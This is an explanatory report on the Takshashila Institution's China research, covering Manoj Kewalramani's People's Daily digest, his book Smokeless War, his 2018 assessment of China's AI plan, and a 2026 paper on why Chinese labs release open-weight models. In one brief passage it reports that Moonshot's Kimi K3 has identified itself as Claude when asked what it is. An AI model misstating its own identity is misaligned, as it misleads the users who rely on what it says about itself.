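# The Takshashila Institution on China's AI and technology policy

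## Takshashila's China research, the People's Daily newsletter and Smokeless War

The Takshashila Institution is a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, India. Its staff publish research and teach short courses to officials, business people, journalists and students. Two of its programmes cover China. The Indo-Pacific Studies Programme follows Chinese politics, foreign policy and defence. The High-Tech Geopolitics programme studies technology as a source of power between states, and produced most of Takshashila's writing on Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026. Manoj Kewalramani, the institution's leading China scholar, chairs the Indo-Pacific programme. In 2018 he wrote an early Indian assessment of China's national AI plan. He has also written a book on China's conduct during the pandemic, and since 2020 he has published a daily digest of the People's Daily, the Chinese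 Communist Party's official newspaper.

Takshashila's weekly China bulletin offers news and analysis "from an Indian interests perspective", according to Newsletterly's *The Takshashila Institution*. Kewalramani explained those interests in *How to read the People's Daily*, a 2023 interview with Jonathan Landreth. India wants trade with China for its growth and its consumers. But it runs its largest trade deficit with China, watches Chinese ships in the Indian Ocean, and sees Beijing helping to arm Pakistan, so many Indians conclude that China does not accept their country's rise. When Takshashila asked specialists and about 700 members of the public to name India's biggest strategic challenges, China topped every list, though Kewalramani called the survey unscientific.

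Kewalramani was a journalist before he became a researcher. He lived in China from 2011 to 2016, and from 2013 he edited English-language digital news at CGTN, the international arm of the state broadcaster. Editors there waited for Xinhua, the state news agency, to carry a story before covering it themselves. During the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, they ran nothing for a long time, then reported how the protests inconvenienced commuters. Kewalramani argued that they should also explain why people were protesting, and got an answer about balance that he thought even the person giving it did not believe. Rupa Publications' profile *Manoj Kewalramani*, online in June 2026, still lists him as chairperson of the Indo-Pacific programme. He has also testified, in 2022 and 2024, before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

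### Who issues what

China is a Party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the government, the courts, the army and much of the economy. Xi Jinping heads the Party as general secretary. The Politburo is a committee of the top leaders, including Xi. Below it is the Central Committee, the larger body in whose name the Party issues its decisions. Premier Li Qiang leads the State Council, China's cabinet, which issues national plans such as the 2017 AI plan. The Central Committee and the State Council issue joint guidelines on large questions, and ministries, provinces and cities then write their own rules to carry them out.

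The People's Daily is the Central Committee's newspaper. Its intended readers are the Party's officials and members, who number nearly 100 million. Kewalramani told Landreth that he never had a serious conversation in China with anyone who found it relevant to daily life. The paper exerts its influence through other media. Once its editors take a position, Xinhua and local outlets repeat it, so even people who read only social media see the message. Kewalramani calls this "command communication".

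### Two newsletters

Takshashila's China readers have two regular publications with easily confused names. Eye on China is the institution's own weekly. Kewalramani used to write it, but a team in the Indo-Pacific programme now does, with signed sections by analysts such as Anushka Saxena and Amit Kumar. Reletter's directory entry, *Eye on China*, lists 214 issues, the latest from early October 2026. Recent issues covered the BRICS summit in New Delhi and Xi's visit to Washington. The weekly draws on sources well beyond the People's Daily. In *It's The Rules, Stupid*, Saxena examined an article on "rules warfare" in the Chinese army's newspaper, and the same issue opened a regular section on what Chinese-language media publish about India.

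Tracking People's Daily is Kewalramani's personal newsletter. He began it in March or April 2020 as a blog of notes for his book, and it grew into a weekday digest that often ran past 2,000 words. It was still appearing in late June 2026, when *Li Meets with Visiting Leaders in Dalian* (2026) identified brain-computer interfaces as an industry Beijing wants to foster. He is known abroad largely for this newsletter, and three long interviews about it give a fairly full account of how he works.

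### How Kewalramani reads the newspaper

Kewalramani starts early in the morning and reads the entire paper, which takes about two and a half hours on an average day. The order of the pages hardly varies. Page one covers the top leaders, especially Xi, and he compares it to a company bulletin about the chief executive. Page two usually has domestic economic stories, page three foreign affairs and page four more domestic news. Next is a theory page, often very dry, where writers interpret a policy or a slogan. World news is near the end, and it is almost the only place where bad news appears, such as inflation in Britain, a train accident or troubles in the United States.

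The layout is so regular that readers can learn from where a story is placed. Kewalramani told Andrew Peaple in *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily, Daily* (2022) that an inspection tour by Xi can take up nearly the whole front page, while the State Council's weekly meeting gets a routine mention. Kewalramani is surprised when Xi isn't at the top of the page. Technology policy can also reach the front page through Xi. In June 2026, Tracking People's Daily's *State Council Discusses Functional Zoning Strategy* (2026) began with a front-page report on Xi's latest article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, about integrating education, science and the training of talent.

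The second signal is repetition. Kewalramani notes when a slogan enters the paper, how often it returns and alongside what other language, and when it drops out. His best example is "common prosperity", a phrase Xi's leadership pushed in August 2021 and many people took to mean redistribution of wealth. Writers in the paper struggled at first to define it, but over the following months they said more and more firmly that it did not mean hard redistribution or a welfare state that would breed lazy people. By May 2022 the premier's annual report had mentioned the phrase once, obliquely, and the head of the trade union federation had used it twice in an article without giving any detail. Kewalramani concluded that the leadership had made it a lower priority and that a serious debate lay behind the change, though he could see the debate only in hindsight.

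He also looks for what the newspaper leaves out. The editors will not run a story about people in locked-down Shanghai who cannot get food, but they will report that officials are making sure this does not happen, which a practised reader takes as an admission that it does. They report economic figures for whichever period looks best, and he has rarely seen them print a year-on-year decline. When the paper omits something important, he sometimes covers it anyway and asks whether the editors lacked space or the Party wanted it kept quiet.

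Changed wording is the hardest of Kewalramani's signals to interpret. In 2021 the paper carried talk of making China "lovable" abroad, and a long commentary recalled how Zhou Enlai's diplomacy had won friends in the 1950s. Kewalramani first thought somebody was advising Xi to drop the abrasive style of Chinese diplomats. On reflection, he told Jordan Schneider in *How to Grok the CCP*, he preferred a more mundane explanation, that the leadership wanted more attention paid to developing countries. Later policy seemed to support this, but the text alone did not show which reading was right. Some of the vagueness is deliberate. If Xi calls for "high quality development" without defining it, local officials have room to experiment, and nobody can blame him when an experiment fails.

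Kewalramani's work responds to a complaint he has about foreign commentary. He thinks outsiders interpret China's actions through their own view of the world, and so overlook how much of the leadership's attention goes to jobs, prices and social stability at home. He thinks they also read too much into single phrases. When Xi used an expression about broken heads and bleeding skulls at the Party's centenary in 2021, foreign media debated whether he was threatening war, but Kewalramani took it as a colloquial phrase meant to stir a home audience. Part of the problem is training, because some people can translate Party documents but know little about how bureaucracies or economies work, while others understand those systems but can't translate the documents. He admits that his own Chinese "leaves much more to be desired" and uses machine translation to get the gist.

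### An AI initiative in the paper

An edition of *Tracking People's Daily* from September 2025 shows how these habits apply to AI. On Tuesday 23 September, China proposed an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at a United Nations meeting in New York on the Global Development Initiative (GDI), Xi's programme for cooperation with poorer countries. Kewalramani's headline for his digest of the *People's Daily* of Thursday 25 September puts Xi's defence of his Xinjiang policy first, a five-year vision for the GDI second and the AI proposal third.

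The coverage on the days before and after helps to interpret that order. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi Visits Xinjiang* (2025) reported that Wednesday's front page was all about Xi's trip to the region for its 70th anniversary, the first time that a leader holding all his offices had led the central delegation there. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Wang Huning's Speech on Xinjiang* (2025) reported that the visit took up the first few pages again on Friday. In Beijing, the New York proposal came out during a week dominated by Xi and the politics of a border region, as Kewalramani's view of the leadership's priorities would suggest, though a foreign reader interested in AI might have considered the proposal the main story of the week.

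The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ties AI to the UN's development goals and to "a community with a shared future for humanity", one of Xi's stock phrases. A month earlier, the State Council had issued a directive under the same "AI+" label on spreading AI through the economy. That directive already listed global cooperation among its fields, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The proposal in New York therefore extended a domestic programme and was less of a departure than the word "new" in the headline suggests.

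The phrase must then stay in use, and this one did. In January 2026, Tracking People's Daily's *Xi Meets ROK President* (2026) covered a front page reporting that Xi had offered AI cooperation to the leaders of South Korea and Ireland on the same day. In April, Liu (2026) repeated the initiative and its five priority areas in the People's Daily and called it a "public good". In August, the theory page carried Xue and Chen's *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026), which uses the same term in its title. By Kewalramani's test, AI cooperation is a settled priority, because it kept its place for almost a year and gained a theoretical explanation, whereas "common prosperity" had faded within months.

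China's State Council reported that participants in New York welcomed the proposal, and Liu writes of partnerships already under way, but both accounts are part of the campaign they describe. A researcher would need budgets, project lists and testimony from the partner governments to establish whether any country has received anything from the proposal.

### Official text and actual policy

The main objection to studying China through the People's Daily is this same gap between instructions and their implementation. Leaders use the newspaper to tell Party members what they want them to believe and do, but a ministry may change the instruction, a province may ignore it, and the money may never arrive.

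Kewalramani concedes much of this. He does not read the paper for news or for the details of social or economic policy, and he told Schneider that anyone who reads only official publications will miss the diversity of thought in China and believe in a unity that does not exist. He argues that central texts should be the start of an inquiry. In a course he sketched for Schneider, students would first learn which department does what. They would read leaders' speeches and accounts of Politburo meetings, then the joint guidelines of the Central Committee and the State Council, which follow a standard pattern of a preamble, a "guiding ideology", principles, targets and rough pathways to reach them. They would then find out how each ministry interpreted the guidelines, sometimes very differently, and what happened in practice. He wants them to draw the whole sequence as a flow chart and see where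 local interests changed the policy as it was implemented. In his own work he adds economic data and foreign correspondents' reporting. For example, an August 2025 edition of Tracking People's Daily included outside reports about Nvidia's chips and the detention of a senior Party diplomat alongside the day's official news.

This is a good reply as a research programme, but a daily digest can deliver only the first stage. The January 2026 edition is mostly long translated passages, some with the Chinese printed alongside, and the author's comments are few and short. In one, the author calls a joint statement by China and Pakistan critical for Indian security. The digest is a reliable record of what the centre wants, but it doesn't cover the results.

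A further point in Kewalramani's favour is that officials in a Party-state watch the People's Daily for cues and act on them. An opinion piece likening video games to opium, an example he recalled loosely for Peaple, can lead several departments to prepare action against the industry. The text is therefore evidence of pressure on officials even before any rule exists, but it is poor evidence of timing. When Beijing suddenly restricted private online education in 2021, bank analysts found a 2014 speech by Xi and said the move had been foreseeable. Kewalramani was unimpressed, remarking that Xi "says a lot of things".

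His own forecasts on China's zero-COVID policy show that the People's Daily was a good guide to how firmly the leaders held to the policy, but not to when they would abandon it. In May 2022 he told Peaple that regular readers of the paper had known from early on that the leadership would not relax its lockdowns, despite foreign press reports of a debate in Beijing. He was right at first. Later that year, when the US commission asked him whether protests might end the policy, he thought it unlikely and expected a gradual phase-out. The government dropped the policy abruptly that December, soon after protests in several cities, and he told Landreth that it had left him "with egg on my face".

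### Smokeless War

The notes that became the newsletter began as research for *Smokeless War: China's Quest for Geopolitical Dominance*, which Bloomsbury India published in 2021. The book covers the pandemic in 2020, from the outbreak in Wuhan to the election of Joe Biden, with chapters on the Party's domestic message, its economic policy, the dispute over the origins of the virus and the decline of relations with the United States. The title comes from a phrase Chinese officials used for the fight against the disease.

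Kewalramani's argument starts in January 2020, when the outbreak seemed to threaten the Party's rule. Two months later, China appeared to have the virus under control while other governments floundered. According to Takshashila's summary of *Smokeless War*, the Party-state set out to turn "a potentially existential crisis into a historic opportunity". It presented its success against the virus as proof that the Chinese system worked better than its rivals. That success also became part of Xi's personal legacy, which Kewalramani later said was why people in China found zero-COVID so hard to criticise even after it ended.

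The means was discourse power (*huayuquan*), the ability to set the terms in which others discuss an issue. Ganesan (2021), in a review also titled *Smokeless War*, defines the term as the right to speak and be heard, or to speak with authority. Italy is the clearest example. State media live-streamed the arrival of Chinese medical teams there, Italian members of parliament received a Chinese-run bilingual magazine, and two foreign ministry spokespersons shared doctored videos that purported to show Italians chanting their thanks while the Chinese anthem played. Complaints about faulty test kits and poor masks then came from several countries, including the Netherlands, Spain and India. Beijing attacked the "irresponsible" media, but it also tightened the certification of exports.

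The Party backed its story with force at home. Kewalramani describes what happened to three critics of Xi. Police detained the law professor Xu Zhangrun for six days, and his university dismissed him. A court sentenced the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang to 18 years in prison. The Party expelled Cai Xia, a retired teacher at its own academy, who was by then abroad. In *Manoj Kewalramani's 'Smokeless War' offers insights into CPC working*, Joshi concludes that discourse power differs from plain propaganda because ruthless policy backs it, and that the leaders most need to win over the Chinese public.

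Reviewers liked the sources best. Joshi praised the extensive use of Chinese media and Chinese experts, and the attention to how Party and state institutions reach decisions. Ganesan remarked that the notes and further reading are half as thick as the main text. Joshi also complained that the book has no index and that its subtitle is misleading, since much of it is closer to a study of the Party's internal workings than of a bid for dominance. Bhattacharjee wrote in *China's changing Party line* that the events already felt distant a few months after they happened, a risk for any book written so close to the news.

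The book's connection to technology policy comes mainly from Bhattacharjee, who reviewed it in August 2021, during Beijing's campaign against Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi, and found some of the campaign's background in it. Kewalramani had observed that the government's recovery measures favoured businesses over people, and that most of those who had borne the losses had neither work nor adequate social security. He cited Li Keqiang, then premier, on the 600 million Chinese whose monthly income was barely 1,000 yuan. Kewalramani wrote that fixing this would take structural reform and with it "a shift in political power". Bhattacharjee inferred that a leadership unwilling to share power chose to put the burden on technology companies and their investors. The guess is reasonable and fits the rise of "common prosperity" that same month. But Bhattacharjee made it after the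 crackdown had begun, and the passages quoted from the book concern inequality and don't forecast a crackdown. Ganesan's review also tells the story of Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder whose Ant Group had to call off its share sale, but the example appears to be the reviewer's own.

Kewalramani gave his views on technology itself in the conversation with Landreth rather than in the book. He judged that Beijing's rules had hurt parts of the consumer technology sector, but credited the government with setting boundaries early to protect domestic stability, steer investment and gain a say in international standards. He also said that India had spent about 0.7 per cent of its national income on research and development since the 1990s, very little of it private money, compared with well over 2 per cent in China. He attributed part of the difference to politics, arguing that ministers and officials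 in a democracy face consequences when public money is wasted, while in China they often do not, so the state can tolerate more waste.

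## The 2018 assessment of China's plan to lead in AI

*China's Quest for AI Leadership* (Kewalramani, 2018) assesses the Chinese government's plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kewalramani expected state direction to produce a large industry, but one with too much investment, too much capacity and products that would struggle abroad. Takshashila published the working paper on 1 October 2018, about eighteen months before he started his digest of the People's Daily. Three days after publication, the Indian news site FactorDaily ran an edited extract, *Breaking down China's AI ambitions* (2018), which lists him as an associate fellow for China studies.

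### The State Council's plan of July 2017

Chinese planners had been interested in intelligent machinery for about a decade before they wrote a plan for AI. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy issued in 2015, promoted such machinery as a way for factories to move into more advanced products. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, and Chinese strategists began to argue about what AI meant for national security. A year later the premier's annual report mentioned AI for the first time. Kewalramani thought the State Council's July 2017 AI plan was partly an attempt to catch up with what Chinese and foreign companies were already doing, and partly a way to gather earlier initiatives into one document.

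The plan has three stages, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China would draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage has a target for the "core" AI industry, whose technology is not specific to any one trade, and another for the related industries that apply it.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
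|---|---|---|
| 2020 | above RMB 150 billion | above RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | above RMB 400 billion | above RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | above RMB 1 trillion | above RMB 10 trillion |

These targets were very large compared with China's AI industry in 2017, which Ernst & Young valued at RMB 15 billion, the industry ministry at RMB 18 billion, Tsinghua University at nearly RMB 24 billion and the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, at RMB 34 billion. On the ministry's figure, the industry would have to double every year for three years to come close to the first target. Kewalramani called that "a rather tall order" and noted a forecast that growth would slow after 2018.

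### Four factors and four roles

Kewalramani organised his assessment around four things any country needs to lead in AI, a list adapted from a report by Jeffrey Ding at the University of Oxford.

Technology and talent come first, and Kewalramani thought China was weakest in these areas. It made only about 16 per cent of the semiconductors it used. In 2016 it spent $227 billion on imported integrated circuits, more than on crude oil, iron ore and primary plastics together. The government wanted to meet 40 per cent of the country's needs at home by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, but it relied on foreign partnerships and acquisitions, which other governments could block. To attract foreign researchers, it offered high salaries, easier visas and housing subsidies. Kewalramani doubted that this would make up for censorship and a walled-off internet, but he noted that more Chinese students were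 coming home after studying abroad.

China had overtaken the United States in the number of AI papers, but between 2011 and 2015 it ranked 34th in the world for how often other researchers cited them. Quality was improving, and Chinese authors made up 23 per cent of presenters at a leading American AI conference in 2017, up from 10 per cent in 2012. Kewalramani still expected numerical quotas to encourage fraud, and he worried about a new regulation that required state-funded scientists to submit their data for review before publishing abroad. The plan also called for China's first AI standards by 2020, but he thought Beijing would have little influence over international standards if other countries came to see Chinese technology as a security problem.

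Many observers thought China had a clear advantage in data, since it had about 800 million internet users and few effective limits on what the state or companies could collect. Kewalramani was more sceptical. More than half of Chinese users considered privacy breaches a severe problem, and the head of the search company Baidu had provoked an outcry by suggesting that Chinese users would trade privacy for convenience. Data from one population also has limits, even in large amounts. Kewalramani attributed a 2015 racism controversy over the selfie app Meitu to the narrowness of its data.

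The last factor is the commercial ecosystem, in which the Party-state has four roles. As a regulator, it restricts companies' use of personal data much more than its own. As an investor, it backs start-ups through central and local funds. As a partner, it chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as national champions in November 2017 and gave each a field to develop. As a consumer, it buys facial recognition and traffic systems, and it expects state-owned companies to adopt new technology too.

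### Command innovation

Kewalramani called this system "command innovation". In his account, the central government announces a priority and sets a numerical target for it. Xi had told the Party that political integrity was the most important test in choosing officials, and that the basic task of local Party organisations was to carry out central decisions. A provincial leader who wants to advance therefore has good reason to promise more than Beijing asked for.

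By May 2018, at least 18 provinces, regions and cities had announced AI plans. According to a Chinese research institute, the 2020 targets for the core AI industry in 12 of them added up to about RMB 429 billion, nearly three times the national target. Beijing was planning a RMB 13.8 billion AI park, and Shanghai wanted several clusters.

Kewalramani argued that government promises lead to waste. Local governments compete for Beijing's approval and for private capital, and they protect their own companies from competitors elsewhere. Investors follow the official signals, so money goes to favoured sectors whether or not customers want the products. Companies sure of state support can get away with poor work. His example was iFlytek, which was accused of using human interpreters to fake a demonstration of its translation software. He also expected the state's choice of national champions to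 make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Once overcapacity appeared, the state would have to intervene again, which would harm quality further.

The RMB 429 billion figure is good evidence that local governments competed to set higher targets, but it is weaker evidence of waste, because setting a target does not require spending money on it. Kewalramani also quoted the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, which judged that local enthusiasm would speed up Chinese AI "considerably" but also risk overcapacity. His forecast gave much more weight to the risk of overcapacity than to faster development.

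### The comparison with robots

Kewalramani compared AI with industrial robots, which Beijing had promoted in much the same way since 2015. The government wanted Chinese factories to make 100,000 robots a year by 2020, and state media reported that they had reached this target in 2017. The country had about 6,500 robotics companies. Yet domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market fell from 32.7 per cent in 2016 to 26.8 per cent in 2017. More robots and more companies had not made Chinese manufacturers more competitive, and he saw a high potential for "a similar story" in AI.

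Chinese robot makers' share of installations in China rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2024, and reached 85 per cent in metalworking and machinery, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), citing the federation's annual survey, reported that they supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in the country in 2025, or 55 per cent. The federation's president credited the national robotics strategy, which Kewalramani had used as a warning.

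Kewalramani relied on a single year's change in market share. Foreign suppliers also grew faster than Chinese ones in 2025, by 27 per cent against 15, and concluding from this that Chinese manufacturers are now in decline would be just as rash. Market share is only part of his case, since companies can win customers by selling at a loss, and the robot industry may still have more factories than it needs. But he used the falling share as his measure of competitiveness, and by that measure the analogy now supports the opposite conclusion.

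### How large the industry became

China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced in March 2026 that the core AI industry was worth more than RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025 and had more than 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) had given a lower official figure for the same year a few months earlier. By either figure, the industry was more than double its 2025 target and had passed its 2030 target five years early. It had grown by almost 70 per cent a year from the ministry's estimate for 2017. Kewalramani's doubts about the pace of growth look much too cautious.

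The official total is hard to check, however, because there is no settled definition of the core industry. Counts of Chinese AI companies in 2018 ranged from 1,011 to 4,040 for the same reason. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry above RMB 550 billion, which would be close to half the national core figure, though Shanghai may be using a wider definition. Kewalramani's argument is another reason for caution, since officials whose careers depend on a target are likely to count generously when they report on it.

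The prediction of overinvestment has held up best, although the evidence for it is indirect. Money and companies crowded into the sectors that Beijing named, as he expected. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies had released more than 300 humanoid robot products, far more than such a young industry is likely to need. But duplication can reflect waste or healthy competition, and only figures on losses, bad debts and idle equipment could show how much of each there has been. In 2017 Chinese start-ups took 48 per cent of the world's venture money for AI, ahead of the American share of 38 per cent. By the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, the United States led in private investment with $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). That comparison leaves out Chinese state money, but it makes overspending look less peculiar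 to the Chinese system.

### Techno-nationalism and foreign chips

Kewalramani named three constraints on China's ambitions. One was that command innovation favoured scale over quality. Another was the collision between protectionism abroad and techno-nationalism at home, where Xi was ready to treat technological self-reliance as a matter of national strength even when it was less efficient. In 2018 the Trump administration banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, which nearly ruined the company. Xi responded that May by calling for core technologies that were "self-developed and controllable". Kewalramani expected each side's policy to harden the other's, with tighter limits on technology transfer, closer scrutiny of Chinese investments and less joint research.

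He was right about the direction. The United States went on to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese AI companies still face the problem despite the drive for self-sufficiency. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) still listed export controls among the main pressures on these companies and said they could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

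Still, a nine-month lag is small for an industry that was expected to have trouble competing at all. The German broadcaster DW said China had gone from as much as five years behind the United States to a few months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a combined index of tests, found that the best-performing model at any given time since 2023 had come from an American developer. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

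Estimates for particular models differ. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, from a company in Hangzhou, and judged it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which warned that the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their research. In July Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely followed ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models on the hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI. The AI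 Index's 2.7 per cent gap between the two countries' top models is a difference in scores, so it is compatible with a lag of several months.

Kewalramani treated a shortage of chips mainly as a loss, but it also forced Chinese engineers to economise. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, credits efficiency for much of their progress. US agencies attribute that progress to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation was not the only explanation. To the extent that the agencies are right, China's dependence on foreign technology has partly moved from hardware to models, and Kewalramani's worry about dependence was better founded than the small gap suggests.

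### Political control

The third constraint was the Party's fear of what AI might do to Chinese society. Kewalramani thought the leaders' immediate concern was jobs, because mass unemployment could threaten stability. They also wanted to control what algorithms showed people. In 2018 Zhang Yiming, founder of the news app Toutiao, had to apologise publicly because the app's recommendations did not follow "core socialist values". Kewalramani argued that such demands hold back innovation and deter foreign researchers.

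Political control did reach the models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the reasons for caution about DeepSeek. But it also found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models, so censorship has not kept foreign customers away. Toutiao turned out to be a poor example as well, since its parent company, ByteDance, also created TikTok. The claim about foreign researchers is harder to judge, because Chinese companies could have caught up by hiring at home whether or not foreigners stayed away. If so, Kewalramani was wrong about how much China needed them, and the trend he had noticed among returning students mattered more than he thought.

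### Where the argument broke down

Kewalramani was too quick to judge China's best AI companies by the condition of the whole industry. If local governments back 100 AI companies and 90 fail, the return on public money may be terrible and the average product poor, but the remaining ten can still be very good. A country's position in AI depends mostly on its best companies. Taxpayers, savers and local governments bear the cost of the failures, but tests of the models don't measure that cost.

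He also misjudged which companies would survive. He thought state support for Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek would close the field to newcomers, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among these champions. In its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model from November 2025, CAISI described a "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more and more companies working at the domestic frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese companies against three American leaders. The rivalry between provinces that Kewalramani considered wasteful may have helped newcomers, because a company that Beijing had not chosen could still seek support from a city that wanted its own champion.

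His wording was more careful than his overall message. He wrote that the constraints "can hinder" China's quest for leadership, and he listed real strengths, including a huge market, plentiful capital and an educated, entrepreneurial workforce. The United States remains ahead with four years left until the plan's final deadline, so the paper's view that China would find it hard to reach first place has been accurate so far. But DeepSeek would have badly surprised a reader who concluded from the paper that Chinese AI products would be second-rate.

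## The 2026 paper on why China gives away AI models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba let anyone download many of their AI models for free, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for access to their most capable models and don't offer them for download. On 7 August 2026, Takshashila's High-Tech Geopolitics programme published *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy. They give five reasons for the Chinese practice and predict that Beijing will start to restrict it around late 2028.

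### Open weights, distillation and inference

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular job. Fully open-source AI would also include the training code and data, which developers seldom release. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private and sells access by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

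Inference means running a trained model to answer users. A company pays for training once per model, but its inference costs rise with every new user. Labs routinely use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, to make smaller versions of their own models. The disputes are about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million. American companies recover such sums by charging for inference, but the developer of an open-weight model has to compete with everyone else who hosts it. In return, Chinese companies have gained many users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues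 (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. They warn that nobody has complete figures on use, because people can run a downloaded model anywhere.

### Cheap training and the $294,000 figure

The simplest of the five reasons is that giving the models away costs less than it seems. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's disclosure that it trained R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, for $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. They compare this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American labs reportedly spend.

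The figure is genuine, but it leaves out the cost of the base model. In their Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues explain that they built R1 on an existing model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. They give the training cost in a supplement. The long version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks that cost down at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour: $202,000 for the experimental forerunner R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1 itself. The base model cost another $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The two sums total about $5.87 million, twenty times the figure Takshashila quotes.

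The comparison with American spending is therefore lopsided, because the R1 figure leaves out "foundational model training". That is the stage OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was referring to in 2023 when he spoke of "much more" than $100 million, as CTV News reported. DeepSeek was still cheap even when the full cost is counted. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares that cost, about $6 million, with the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost. But the $200 million estimate is a better guide to the decisions Chinese companies faced in 2026, and a company that releases a model for free at that cost is giving away a lot.

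Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the savings partly to model design. DeepSeek uses a mixture of experts, an architecture that activates only a fraction of the parameters for each request. Chinese labs also avoid repeating work by building on one another's published models. The other explanation is distillation, but the evidence for it varies by model. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and one referee thought other labs' replications showed that the method could work without such examples. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude when asked what it is. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale.

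### Prestige, prices, state capital and infrastructure

Prestige is the second reason. R1's release wiped roughly $1 trillion off technology stocks and showed that a Chinese lab could compete at the frontier. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the Party-state was involved in the release. They think officials noticed the admiration abroad and decided to encourage what companies were already doing. In July 2026 Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He announced a 29-country AI cooperation body, WAICO, and promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries. He also called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The speech is good evidence of what the leadership wants now, but it came too late to explain why DeepSeek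 began releasing models. A 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more useful for that, because he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned respect.

Free models also undercut American labs. Once a free model is good enough for most commercial work, customers question paying a premium, and lower revenue leaves American labs less to spend on their next models. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for K3 on its own service, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Investors saw a threat to Chinese labs as well as American ones. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese competitor with its own open models, fell by almost 30 per cent.

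In March 2024, before Moonshot had released any model weights, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that companies that were behind might do it. In August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2, he described openness as a mixture of belief and market strategy, since a start-up could build a legal assistant on K2 and become a customer. By his earlier reasoning, a Chinese company that took the lead would have a reason to stop giving away its models, whatever Beijing wanted.

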